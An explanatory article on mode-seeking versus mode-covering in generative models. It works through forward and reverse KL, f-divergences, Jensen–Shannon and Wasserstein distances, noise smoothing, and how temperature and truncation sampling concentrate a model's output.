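# Mode-seeking and mode-covering in generative models, and how samples can tell them apart

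## What it means to seek or to cover the modes of a distribution

A generative model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that produces new items resembling a collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences. The examples usually form clusters. Photographs of animals, for instance, fall into large and small groups of similar pictures, called modes. A model that fails to reproduce the whole collection can be mode-seeking or mode-covering. A mode-seeking model puts more probability on the dense regions of the data than the data do, and less or none elsewhere, so its output tends to look good but leaves out whole kinds of item. A mode-covering model keeps some probability everywhere the data have some, even if it then also produces items unlike anything in the data.

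### Distributions, samples and densities

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes in detail the usual mathematical account, which treats the training examples as independent draws from an unknown probability distribution p, called the data distribution. The model has its own distribution, q, and each run of the model draws one sample from it. Training adjusts the network to bring q close to p. Nobody can write down p for photographs, so the comparison always relies on a finite set of examples. The support of a distribution is the region where it has any probability.

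For images and other continuous data, p and q are densities, meaning probability per unit of volume. A density must never be negative, and it must add up to one over the whole space. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a network outputs a number E(x) for every image x. Then exp(−E(x)) is always positive, and dividing it by its total over all images, Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx, gives a proper density q(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. But for most high-dimensional problems, nobody can compute Z. The main families of model avoid computing it in different ways, and the method they use determines whether a user can obtain the probability of a given item or can only draw samples.

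Autoregressive models, which include most large language models, build an item piece by piece, drawing each piece from a distribution that depends on the pieces before it. The probability of the whole item is the product q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Each of these distributions sums to one by construction, so the product is exact without a Z.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses each example into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the example from the code. Training keeps the codes close to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, so decoding a random code from that distribution yields a new item. The training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

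In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into an item, and a second network, the discriminator, classifies items as real or generated. The two networks are trained against each other. The generator outputs an item but not the probability of generating it.

Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in many small steps, using a network trained to clean up noisy examples. Flow models also turn noise into data, either by following a learned velocity field or, in the older normalizing flows, by applying an invertible map. Because the map is invertible, we can compute how it changes volume, which gives an exact density.

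A diffusion model has to run its network many times to generate one image. To make generation faster, developers distill the model by training a student to imitate the slow teacher in one or a few steps. The student has its own distribution q, which may differ from the teacher's.

The literature disagrees on whether diffusion models have explicit or implicit likelihoods. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances*, list them with VAEs among the models whose likelihood can be evaluated, and put GANs among those that define it only implicitly. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) classes both diffusion models and GANs as implicit. Much of the difference depends on the sampler. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) explain in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* that exact likelihoods are available when a deterministic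 equation generates the samples, whereas researchers had reported only lower bounds for stochastic samplers. Computing time matters too. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network that outputs the density directly and evaluated 50,000 small images in 12 seconds. An ordinary diffusion network of the same kind would have needed more than three hours.

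Even an exact q(x) is not enough to compare the two distributions, because p(x) is unknown. Samples are the only thing available from both the real data and every model family.

### Peaks, clusters and classes

In statistics, the mode is the point where a distribution is highest. That point is better called a peak here, because in high dimensions it has little to do with what a model produces.

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near its mode. Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which is a list of d = 3,072 numbers, and let each number vary independently around mid-grey with standard deviation σ. The density is highest at the uniformly grey image. But a sample's squared distance from that image is a sum of 3,072 squared deviations that average σ² each, so the distance is close to σ√d, about 55σ, and fluctuates by less than σ. The density at that distance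 is lower than at the peak by a factor of e^(d/2), roughly 10^667. Samples still land there because the amount of space at distance r from the centre grows as r^(d−1). The chance of landing at distance r is therefore proportional to r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2σ²), which is largest at r = σ√(d−1). The thin shell where samples fall is the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) points out that no sample from a Gaussian centred on the grey image looks grey. *StressDream* (2026) describes the same shell for the Gaussian noise behind a video generator, where the all-zero vector has the highest density but practically never comes up.

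Trained networks behave similarly. In experiments that Nalisnick and colleagues discuss, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one. Another model, trained on photographs of frogs, ships, trucks and the like, gave higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its training images, but never generated a house number.

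Karczewski and colleagues deliberately searched for the peaks, using a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards high density. With a model of small photographs, the sampler found images with higher density than any of the 512 ordinary samples drawn for comparison at each noise level. The images were blurry, and with larger models some looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density. A model that actually sought peaks would therefore produce bland, simplified pictures, which is not what most people mean by a mode-seeking model.

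The Gaussian is misleading in one respect, because its samples all have nearly the same density and real images do not. Guth and colleagues estimated the densities of 50,000 photographs and found that the highest was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. The densest images showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least dense were full of fine texture. How often a kind of image appears depends on its probability, which is density times volume. Both kinds are ordinary members of the same dataset only because the low-density kind occupies a volume larger by nearly the same factor.

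For this reason, the useful definition of a "mode" is a region that holds a noticeable share of the probability, a cluster of similar items. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* (2026) defines modes formally as separate regions A₁ to A_K, each with a positive probability π_k under the data, and allows some probability to lie outside all of them. This definition does not specify how to choose the regions. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses an algorithm to group the training images by distance and treats each group as a mode. Such distances are usually computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers a pretrained network uses to represent images or text, so a different network may well give different modes.

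Other papers treat labelled classes as the modes. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2023) gives the example of a generator of animal pictures that has dropped modes because it can only make dogs. Classes are convenient because the labels already exist, but they need not match the clusters. The class "dog" may contain dozens of clusters, and a husky may be closer to a wolf than to a poodle. If a generator's only dogs are poodles, a check by breed would detect the missing dogs, but a check by class would not.

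### The different ways to concentrate or spread

The simplest failure is a dropped mode, a region that has probability π_k > 0 in the data but zero under the model. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* calls this hard collapse and distinguishes it from soft collapse, in which the model gives the region some probability, but at most a small fraction of π_k.

Under sharpening, the model still produces every mode, but it produces the common ones too often and the rare ones too seldom. Tests of evaluation metrics often imitate something close to this. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a new metric, uses test data with seven clusters and gradually moves generated samples out of six of them into the seventh. The six clusters thin out together and disappear only at the end. *Metric Space Magnitude* calls this "simultaneous" mode dropping and compares it with "sequential" mode dropping, which empties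 the clusters one after another.

A model can also narrow, reaching every mode in the right proportion but varying too little within each. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, show this on data made of several Gaussian blobs. A plain GAN missed some of the blobs. Adding a gradient penalty, a standard term that steadies the discriminator's training, fixed that, but the samples then clustered too tightly inside each blob. They attribute this to many different noise inputs producing almost the same output. Whether a model has narrowed or dropped modes depends, however, on how the modes are defined. The generator that makes only poodles has narrowed if "dog" is one mode, but has dropped modes if each breed is one.

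Overspread is the opposite failure, in which the model also produces samples where the data have none. It often takes the form of a bridge between two modes. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), a physics paper on the behaviour of nuclear matter, reports a clear example in which a model trained to give its data high probability found both of the separated peaks but put a false strip of probability between them. The harm depends on the use. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), robot controllers learned from demonstrations that solved the same task in several ways. A controller that could output only one action for each situation averaged the ways together and failed every time. Generative controllers reproduced nearly all of the ways, but on the two hardest tasks, with sixteen ways each, they succeeded in only 37 to 52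 percent of attempts. The paper links these failures to broad bridges of invalid actions between the valid ones. This association is consistent with overspread causing the failures but doesn't prove it.

Researchers have used "mode collapse" for most of these. Mao and colleagues use it for a generator that produces one or a few modes and ignores the rest. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) uses it more broadly for any loss of diversity and of modes relative to the data. Lin and colleagues divide it into inter-mode collapse, which is dropping, and intra-mode collapse, which is narrowing. *CADMA* uses it for too many generated samples in one place, and "mode dropping" for too few in a place that still has some. A mode with no generated samples counts as neither and lowers a separate score. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) uses the term for a language model that puts nearly all its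 probability on its training examples, which most people would call memorization. Such a model could have every mode of the data in the right proportion.

Two related terms can also cause confusion. "Model collapse" usually refers to the decay of models trained on the output of earlier models, but *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts at least eight definitions across 28 papers, one of which is the disappearance or blending of modes. Mao and colleagues use "mode seeking" in their title in the opposite of its usual sense, for a method that pushes a GAN to find the minor modes it would otherwise miss. Checking which regions lost probability and where that probability went is safer than relying on these terms.

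### A world with five cells

As an example, suppose every possible picture falls into one of five cells. Cells A to D hold four kinds of realistic picture, ordered from most to least common. Cell E holds unrealistic pictures, such as animals with five legs, which never appear in the data. Each column of the table adds up to one, apart from rounding.

| Cell | Data p | Dropping model q | Sharpened model q | Overspread model q |
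|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| E (unrealistic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The dropping model never produces D. It divides D's tenth among A, B and C in proportion to their size, so their ratio stays 4 to 3 to 2, and anyone who looked only at those cells would find nothing wrong.

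The sharpened model squares each p and rescales the results to sum to one, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of one half. A's probability rises by a third, B's stays the same, C's falls by a third and D's falls by two thirds. The model still covers the full support, but D now appears on average once in 30 samples, compared with once in 10 in the data. A batch of 50 samples has an 18 percent chance of containing no D, and a batch without D makes this model hard to distinguish from the dropping model.

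Both of these models are mode-seeking. Every item they produce is realistic, so their fidelity (how closely samples resemble real items) is perfect, but their coverage (the share of the data's variety that they reproduce) is reduced.

The overspread model samples from the data distribution 90% of the time and from cell E the other 10%. It is mode-covering because it produces all four real cells in the right ratio, though each has 10% less probability than in the data. It is also more diverse than the data, if diversity means how much a model's samples differ from one another, since it makes five kinds of item instead of four. The fifth kind does not occur in the data, so a rise in diversity alone is not evidence of better coverage.

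A table like this does not show narrowing, because each cell counts as a single unit. A model that produced only one picture for each of A, B, C and D, in the proportions 4:3:2:1, would match p perfectly.

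## How the training objective favours seeking or covering

Training adjusts a network's parameters to minimise one number, the objective. For a generative model, that number usually measures how different q is from p. Nearly all such measures are zero only when q matches p exactly, but they differ in how heavily they penalise dropped modes and samples in empty space. An imperfect model can therefore end up seeking or covering depending on which measure its developers chose.

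### The two directions of the KL divergence

The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its value depends on which distribution comes first:

forward KL = KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

reverse KL = KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

The sums run over all cells x and become integrals for continuous data. Natural logarithms give values in nats. Forward KL averages the log-ratio over real data, while reverse KL averages it over the model's samples.

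Single terms of these sums can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret. But p and q both sum to one, so adding q(x) − p(x) to every forward term, and p(x) − q(x) to every reverse term, does not change the totals. It does make every term zero or positive. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, uses this form. The cost of one cell is then

forward: p · log(p/q) − p + q

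reverse: q · log(q/p) − q + p

If the model never produces a cell that occurs in the data, the forward penalty is infinite, because log(p/q) grows without limit as q shrinks to zero. The reverse penalty is exactly the cell's probability in the data, because q · log(q/p) shrinks to zero along with q, leaving only p in the formula.

Now take a cell that the model produces but that never occurs in the data. The forward formula reduces to q, so the penalty for producing unrealistic items is exactly the probability that the model puts on them. The reverse penalty is infinite, because log(q/p) grows without limit as p shrinks to zero. A model that has to make some mistake can therefore keep its forward KL low by spreading out its probability, and its reverse KL low by leaving out parts of the data.

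The five-cell example gives these totals, in nats:

| | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.076 | 0.105 |
| Reverse KL | 0.105 | 0.063 | infinite |

The value 0.105 appears twice because it equals log(1/0.9) in both cases. The missing cell D accounts for 0.100 of the dropping model's 0.105, and the slight excess in A, B and C accounts for the rest. In the sharpened model, D appears a third as often as it should, which contributes 0.043 in the forward direction and 0.030 in the reverse direction. The overproduced cell A contributes 0.018 forward and 0.020 reverse.

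The infinite values come from probabilities of exactly zero. The dropping model's forward KL would be 1.06 if it produced D once in a million samples, and 2.44 if it produced D once in a trillion. Forward KL strictly rules out a probability of zero, but the penalty for making a mode extremely rare grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

### Which direction a developer can compute

Minimizing forward KL requires only samples of real data. Forward KL equals the average of −log q(x) over those samples plus a constant that does not depend on the model, so minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood training. Autoregressive models train this way, and VAEs minimize an upper bound on the same quantity.

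Ordinary diffusion training is also a forward method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*, prove that the squared error in the network's estimate of ∇ log p at each noise level, suitably weighted, equals a constant plus the forward KL between the true path from noise to data and the model's path. Developers often drop the weights, which makes the objective a reweighted version of this KL.

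Computing reverse KL requires the density p of the real data. The blog post *gans and divergence minimization* splits minimizing reverse KL into two goals: the model q should spread its probability widely (high entropy), and its samples should have high density under p. Without the entropy term, the best model would put all its probability on the highest point of p.

Physicists can often compute p(x), up to the constant Z, for the possible arrangements of a group of particles, though nobody can for photographs. They have a formula for the energy E(x) but no samples. The missing Z only adds a constant to the reverse KL, so most networks trained to sample from such formulas have used the reverse KL or a closely related objective, as Wang and colleagues note. In such work, researchers often choose the direction of the KL based more on whether they have a formula or samples than on what they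 want the model to do.

### Fitting one peak to two

The standard illustration fits a single Gaussian to data with two peaks. Let the data distribution p be an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and let the model q be N(μ, σ²).

Suppose the data distribution p has two equal peaks, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the model q is a single Gaussian N(μ, σ²). Minimizing forward KL means minimizing the average of −log q(x) over the data, which is ½ log(2πσ²) + E[(x − μ)²]/(2σ²). Setting the derivatives to zero makes μ the mean of the data and σ² its variance. The mean is 0, and the variance is 1 within each peak plus 3² for the peaks' distance from the centre, so the best fit is N(0, 10). *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) also shows that the best Gaussian matches the mean and variance of p, whatever p is.

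| Model q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), across both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), on one peak | 8.31 | 0.69 |

N(0, 10) covers both peaks but describes the data poorly. About 25 percent of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2 percent of the data lie. Still, forward KL is 18 times higher for the one-peak fit. Reverse KL is lower for the one-peak fit, at 0.69. Even the best Gaussian centred on zero, which has a standard deviation of about 2.7 rather than the 3.2 of N(0, 10), has a reverse KL of 0.84.

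The one-peak fit has a reverse KL divergence of about log 2, or 0.69, because q is twice as high as p near x = 3, where p has only half its probability. The tiny overlap between the peaks lowers the figure slightly. Moving the peaks further apart hardly changes it, but the forward KL divergence of the same fit keeps growing. With peaks at −m and m, the forward KL is about m² − log 2, which reaches about 99 at m = 10.

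A model that exactly matches one well-separated cluster with a share w of the data has a reverse KL of log(1/w), whatever the cluster's height. Minka shows this with a mixture of a tall, narrow Gaussian and a short, wide one. Strongly mode-seeking objectives favour the cluster with more probability, which need not contain the highest peak. The term "mode-seeking" therefore fits the definition of a mode as a cluster better than its definition as a peak.

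The two directions also differ in how hard the fitting is. An interactive demonstration on the blog Graduate Descent fits a Gaussian to a movable mixture. In the forward direction the problem is convex, so the optimizer always reaches the one best solution. In the reverse direction the optimizer can get stuck on any cluster, depending on where it started, and may well settle on a small one even though a larger one would give a lower reverse KL.

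A model can also be too restricted in ways other than having a single peak. Minka considers two binary variables x and y that are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, and a model that has to treat them as independent. Minimizing forward KL gives each variable its correct probabilities, which produces (0, 0) with probability 1/16, (1, 1) with 9/16, and each of the impossible pairs with 3/16. The model covers both modes but puts three eighths of its probability on pairs that never occur. It also makes the common mode nine times as likely as the rare one instead of three times, so covering every mode does not guarantee the right proportions. Minimizing reverse KL puts all the probability on (1, 1).

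A model with independent coordinates cannot produce both real pairs without also producing the two impossible ones. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025) turns this observation into a theorem for mixtures of any number of components. When the components are far enough apart, the model with independent coordinates that minimises reverse KL puts nearly all its probability in the region of a single component.

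This vocabulary is older than modern generative models. Minka, following earlier work, calls a divergence inclusive if it requires q > 0 wherever p > 0, and exclusive if it allows the model to leave regions out. A "zero-forcing" divergence, such as reverse KL, forces q(x) = 0 wherever p(x) = 0. Researchers usually credit the contrast between mode-covering and mode-seeking divergences to Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006).

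### When the direction stops mattering

All these examples use a model that cannot match the data. If q can equal p, both directions have the same minimum, zero, at the same place. They also agree near that minimum. Write q(x) = p(x)(1 + ε(x)), where ε is the relative error in each cell. Because p and q both sum to one, Σ p·ε = 0. Expanding the logarithms gives

forward KL = ½ Σ p·ε² − ⅓ Σ p·ε³ + …

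reverse KL = ½ Σ p·ε² − ⅙ Σ p·ε³ + …

The forward and reverse KL have the same leading term and differ only in terms of third order and higher in the errors. The sharpened model has errors of up to two thirds, and its forward KL is 21 percent higher than its reverse KL. A mixture of nine tenths p and one tenth the sharpened model has errors ten times smaller. Its two divergences are 0.000564 and 0.000559, which differ by less than one percent.

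The direction therefore affects the result only if the model cannot represent p or if training stops before reaching it, including at a local minimum. Real models always fall somewhat short of p, so the direction still has some effect, which shrinks as they get closer. But the expansion requires the relative error to be small in every cell. A model that is perfect except for dropping one mode with a thousandth of the data has a reverse KL of only 0.001 and an infinite forward KL.

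Zhang and colleagues trained a flexible model with reverse KL on seven Gaussians arranged in a circle, and it covered all seven. To help it detect distant clusters early on, they added noise to the data and the model's samples and gradually reduced the noise. For images of handwritten digits, they trained with forward KL for 20 epochs to prevent collapse, then switched to reverse KL. The resulting samples were sharper than those of a model that continued with forward KL.

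Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, argue that the usual rule, that reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers them, comes from fitting restricted models. They study a generator whose training moves each sample a little at every step. For a broad class of divergences, a sample at x moves in the direction of ∇ log r, where r = p/q is the ratio of the data density to the model density. This direction leads towards places where the model gives too little probability relative to the data. The choice of divergence affects only the speed, which is multiplied by 1 for reverse KL and by r for forward KL. Where the model is nearly right, r is close to 1 and the two methods move samples in almost the same way. Where the model gives a region a third of the probability it should have, forward KL moves the samples there three times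 as fast as reverse KL.

Under forward KL, samples speed up as they enter regions the model covers less well. This spreads them out, so moving faster does not always fill a gap sooner. Wang and Yu derive how strongly the flow must converge on a region to guarantee that the next step improves it, and the threshold is higher for forward KL than for reverse KL. The extra speed can also amplify errors where the model has few samples for estimating q. In Wang and Yu's tests, reverse KL reached all 40 clusters of a two-dimensional mixture. Like Zhang and colleagues, they protected against early collapse with schedules that weaken the pull of the data at first or start with a broad estimate of q. Both groups' experiments show that reverse KL can achieve full coverage, but not that it does so reliably without such schedules.

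### A family of divergences

Both KL directions belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(p||q) = Σ q(x) · f(p(x)/q(x))

The function f assigns a penalty to each value of the ratio t = p/q. A large t means that the model produces too few samples from a region, and a small t means that it produces too many. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = −log t gives reverse KL. Developers can choose f deliberately. For example, *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) takes a loss that had matched only the gradients of the KL divergence and extends it to the whole family of f-divergences. It uses the choice of f to control how far several kinds of generative model seek or cover modes.

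Li and Farnia (2023), in *Mode-Seeking Divergences*, asked which members of the family are mode-seeking and answered with four conditions on f:

1. f(t)/t stays below some finite limit as t grows.
2. f is not a straight line from any point below t = 1 onwards.
3. f is strongly convex from 0 to some point above 1, meaning that its curvature there never falls below a fixed positive amount.
4. On such a stretch, the curvature of f is continuous and never increases with t.

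The first condition matters most. When q shrinks to zero in a region, its term q·f(p/q) approaches p times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows, so the penalty for dropping a mode is finite if that limit is finite. For forward KL, f(t)/t = log t, which grows without bound. The second condition excludes functions whose divergence is zero for some models that differ from the data. Li and Farnia call a divergence weakly mode-seeking if it meets conditions 1 and 2, strongly mode-seeking if it also meets condition 3, and uniformly mode-seeking if it meets all four.

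Their main theorem applies to data made of k clusters, each symmetric and with a single peak, such as Gaussians. The model is one distribution of the same kind, chosen to minimize D_f. Let σ be the standard deviation of the widest cluster in its widest direction, Δ the smallest distance between two cluster centres, and γ = σ/Δ. A small γ means that the clusters are far apart. The theorem bounds the distance from the model's centre to the nearest cluster centre:

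- With a weakly mode-seeking divergence, the distance is at most a constant times σ.
- With a strongly mode-seeking divergence, it is at most a constant times σ · δ(γ), where δ depends on f and goes to zero as γ does. The further apart the clusters are, the more accurately the model finds one of them.
- With a uniformly mode-seeking divergence, a similar bound holds whose constant does not depend on k, as long as the clusters are far enough apart.

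None of the bounds depends on the number of dimensions. Li and Farnia's table of common divergences, from the most to the least mode-seeking, includes these:

| Divergence | f(t) | Class | δ(γ) shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman χ² | 1/t − 1 | uniformly mode-seeking | γ^(1/3) |
| Reverse KL | −log t | uniformly mode-seeking | γ^(1/3) · √(−log γ) |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t log(t/(t+1)) − log((t+1)/4)] | uniformly mode-seeking | γ^(1/3) · √(−log γ) |
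| Squared Hellinger | 2(1 − √t) | uniformly mode-seeking | γ^(1/5) |
| Total variation | max(1 − t, 0) | weakly mode-seeking | does not shrink |
| Forward KL | t log t | mode-covering | no bound |
| Pearson χ² | (t − 1)² | mode-covering | no bound |

The classes behave differently when a Gaussian is fitted to a mixture of two clusters, one around 0 with three quarters of the probability and one with the remaining quarter that moves away from 0. With the uniformly mode-seeking divergences, the centre of the fit returns to 0 as the distance between the clusters grows. With total variation, it stays within a fixed distance of 0. With forward KL and Pearson χ², it lies between the two clusters and moves away from 0 as the second cluster does.

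The theorem covers only a single-peaked model fitted to data with several clusters. Li and Farnia leave neural networks that can produce many clusters to future work. Their proof is also about the best possible fit, which gradient training may not find. The single-peak restriction mattered in their GAN experiments on mixtures of 8 and 25 Gaussians. A generator that could produce only one Gaussian settled on one of the clusters, while a generator with more layers, trained with the same objective, captured more of them. Whether the divergence explains mode collapse in practical GANs is a separate dispute.

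### The disagreement over Jensen–Shannon

GANs brought another member of the family to prominence. As *f-GAN* (2016) recalls, the original GAN approximately minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares p and q with their average m = ½(p + q):

JS = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m)

Because m is positive wherever p or q is, JS is never infinite. It cannot exceed log 2.

Li and Farnia found four incompatible descriptions of JS in earlier work. Some researchers called it comparatively mode-seeking, others comparatively mode-covering, others neither, and others one or the other depending on the situation. Only the work that called it neither rested on theoretical analysis. The rest relied on experiments or informal reasoning. For example, the blog post *How to Train your Generative Models?* gave an informal argument that JS should behave about halfway between the two KL directions because it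 contains a bit of both.

On the five cells, JS is 0.036 for the dropping model, 0.017 for the sharpened model and 0.036 for the overspread model. The first and last values are exactly equal because swapping p and q doesn't change JS. It penalises dropping a tenth of the data as much as putting a tenth of the samples on animals with five legs. These results don't support calling JS mode-seeking or mode-covering.

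In the two-peak example, JS can favour either covering or seeking, depending on how far apart the peaks are. With peaks at −3 and 3, JS is about 0.13 for the wide fit N(0, 10) and about 0.21 for the fit to one peak, so minimizing it leads to a wide fit. With peaks at −10 and 10, JS is about 0.40 for the corresponding wide fit, N(0, 101), and 0.22 for the one-peak fit, so minimizing it now favours the one-peak fit, as Li and Farnia's theorem implies for clusters that are far enough apart.

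Minka had already described this dependence on distance for a family of divergences that runs from reverse KL to forward KL as a number α goes from 0 to 1. A model trained on a divergence between these two can represent several modes but ignores those too far from the bulk of the probability, and α determines the cutoff distance. Much of the disagreement over JS may therefore come from testing clusters at different distances.

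### Wasserstein distances

A divergence built from the ratio p/q does not depend on the distance between items. In the five-cell table, moving probability from A to B has the same effect on KL whether or not the pictures in B closely resemble those in A. Wasserstein distances do depend on the distance between items, because they are based on how far probability must move to turn the model's distribution into the data's. Moving a unit of probability from x to y adds ‖x − y‖^a to a total, and the smallest possible total determines the Wasserstein distance. With a = 1, this is the distance used in the Wasserstein GAN.

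Li and Farnia prove that these distances are not mode-seeking. In the simplest case, the data form three equal clusters, so narrow that they are almost points, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the model produces a single point. With a = 1, the average distance to the data is 0.67 if that point is a corner and 0.58 if it is the centre of the triangle. The best single point is the centre, where there are no data. With a = 2, the best point is always the mean of the data. When the data lie on a line, small values of a force the model onto a data point, but in two or more dimensions Li and Farnia construct counterexamples for every a above zero. For a up to 2, they also prove that the best single-peaked fit can be arbitrarily far from every cluster.

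The results of Li and Farnia's GAN experiments agree in direction with the theory. On Gaussian mixtures, Wasserstein GANs covered all the clusters but produced more poor-quality samples, even with deeper generators. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Li and Farnia measured sharpness by how confidently a classifier labelled each image (maximum 1) and diversity by how evenly the labels spread over the ten classes (maximum 10). The original GAN scored 0.75 for sharpness and 9.23 for diversity, against 0.49 and 9.72 for the basic Wasserstein GAN. The diversity measure counts only classes, so it would miss any loss of variety within them.

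Many GANs combine an f-divergence with the Wasserstein distance by limiting how steeply the discriminator's output can change, which steadies training. The resulting hybrid objective uses an intermediate distribution that is close to the data in Wasserstein distance and close to the model in f-divergence. Li and Farnia prove that the hybrid stays mode-seeking if its f-divergence is, provided the Wasserstein part has enough weight relative to the width of the clusters. The Wasserstein part also solves a problem with finite data. Each training example is strictly a tiny separate cluster, so a single-peaked model that perfectly minimized a strongly mode-seeking divergence against the training set would shrink onto one example. On CIFAR-10, a hybrid GAN scored 0.73 and 9.61, so its samples were nearly as sharp as the original GAN's and nearly as diverse as those of the Wasserstein GANs.

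### Adding noise before comparing

Adding the same kind of random noise to the data and to the model's samples before comparing them can make reverse KL much less mode-seeking. If the noise is Gaussian, the noisy distributions are equal only when the original ones are, so matching the data exactly is still optimal. However, the noise changes how heavily the objective penalises models that don't match.

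A wide fit to two peaks has a high reverse KL because many of its samples land in the valley between the peaks, where p is tiny and log(q/p) is large. Noise moves some of the data into the valley. In the two-peak example, noise with standard deviation s simply adds s² to every variance:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Reverse KL of N(0, 10) | Reverse KL of N(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
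| 1 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.31 |

Without noise, the one-peak fit has the lower loss. With noise of standard deviation 1, the wide fit's loss is less than half that of the one-peak fit. With a standard deviation of 3, the data's two peaks merge into one broad hump. The wide fit, N(0, 10), matches this hump almost exactly once the same noise is added to it, while the one-peak fit is visibly off-centre.

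An objective that used only heavy noise would work poorly, because heavy noise also hides the detail within each mode. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence*, therefore sum reverse KLs at many noise levels. They plot the objective for a single Gaussian fitted to two very narrow peaks, also at −3 and 3. At low noise the best fit sits on one peak, and at high noise it sits between them and covers both. They argue that high noise levels lead the model to neighbouring modes and low levels keep it from losing those it has found.

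Wang and colleagues object that the sum is still a form of reverse KL and has no strong theoretical guarantee of finding every mode. The result depends on the range of noise levels and their weights, because noise much smaller than the gap between two modes leaves almost no probability between them. This also matters outside physics, because some methods for distilling diffusion models into fast students minimize the same noisy reverse KL, with the teacher supplying the noisy version of p.

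## How temperature, truncation and guidance concentrate a trained model

After training, developers choose sampling settings, which change q without changing the network. Most of the common settings concentrate q, so a model trained with forward KL to cover the data can still produce mode-seeking output.

### Temperature

Temperature raises the model's probabilities to a power and rescales them to sum to one:

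q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)

Sampling at T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between common and rare items, and higher ones narrow them. If a model matches the five-cell data perfectly, so that q = p, sampling at T = 0.5 squares its four nonzero probabilities to give 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.30. Dividing by that sum gives the sharpened model's probabilities, 0.533, 0.300, 0.133 and 0.033.

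Temperature can also undo sharpening. Sampling the sharpened model at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and, after renormalizing, returns p exactly. Temperature cannot repair the dropping model, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Language models apply temperature to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a score for each possible next token, and the sampler divides the scores by T before turning them into probabilities. This differs from applying the formula to whole texts. Suppose a text starts with X with probability 0.6 and with Y with probability 0.4. X is followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and Y is always followed by the same ending. The Y text then has probability 0.4, and each X text has probability 0.06. At T = 0.5, the formula for whole texts raises the probability of the Y text to 82 percent, while token-by-token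 temperature lowers it to 31 percent.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that the exact version quickly requires too much computation as texts grow. They also tried generating sentences normally and rejecting those to which the model gave a low probability. This came closer to the exact version and gave slightly better samples for the same diversity, but it became exponentially slower as the threshold rose.

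### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation removes unlikely options entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9. Min-p sampling, as *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines it, drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

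The table applies three settings to the overspread model, treating each cell as a token.

| Cell | Overspread model | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.512 | 0.444 | 0.396 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.288 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.128 | 0.222 | 0.198 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| E (unrealistic) | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.110 |

Top-k removes the unrealistic cell, E, but also removes D, leaving exactly the dropping model. Nucleus sampling does worse here because A, B and C total only 0.81, so it adds E, the next most likely cell, and stops at 0.91 without D. These settings use only the model's probabilities, so they treat a rare real item the same as an equally rare mistake. They improve fidelity only if the model's mistakes are generally less likely than its good output.

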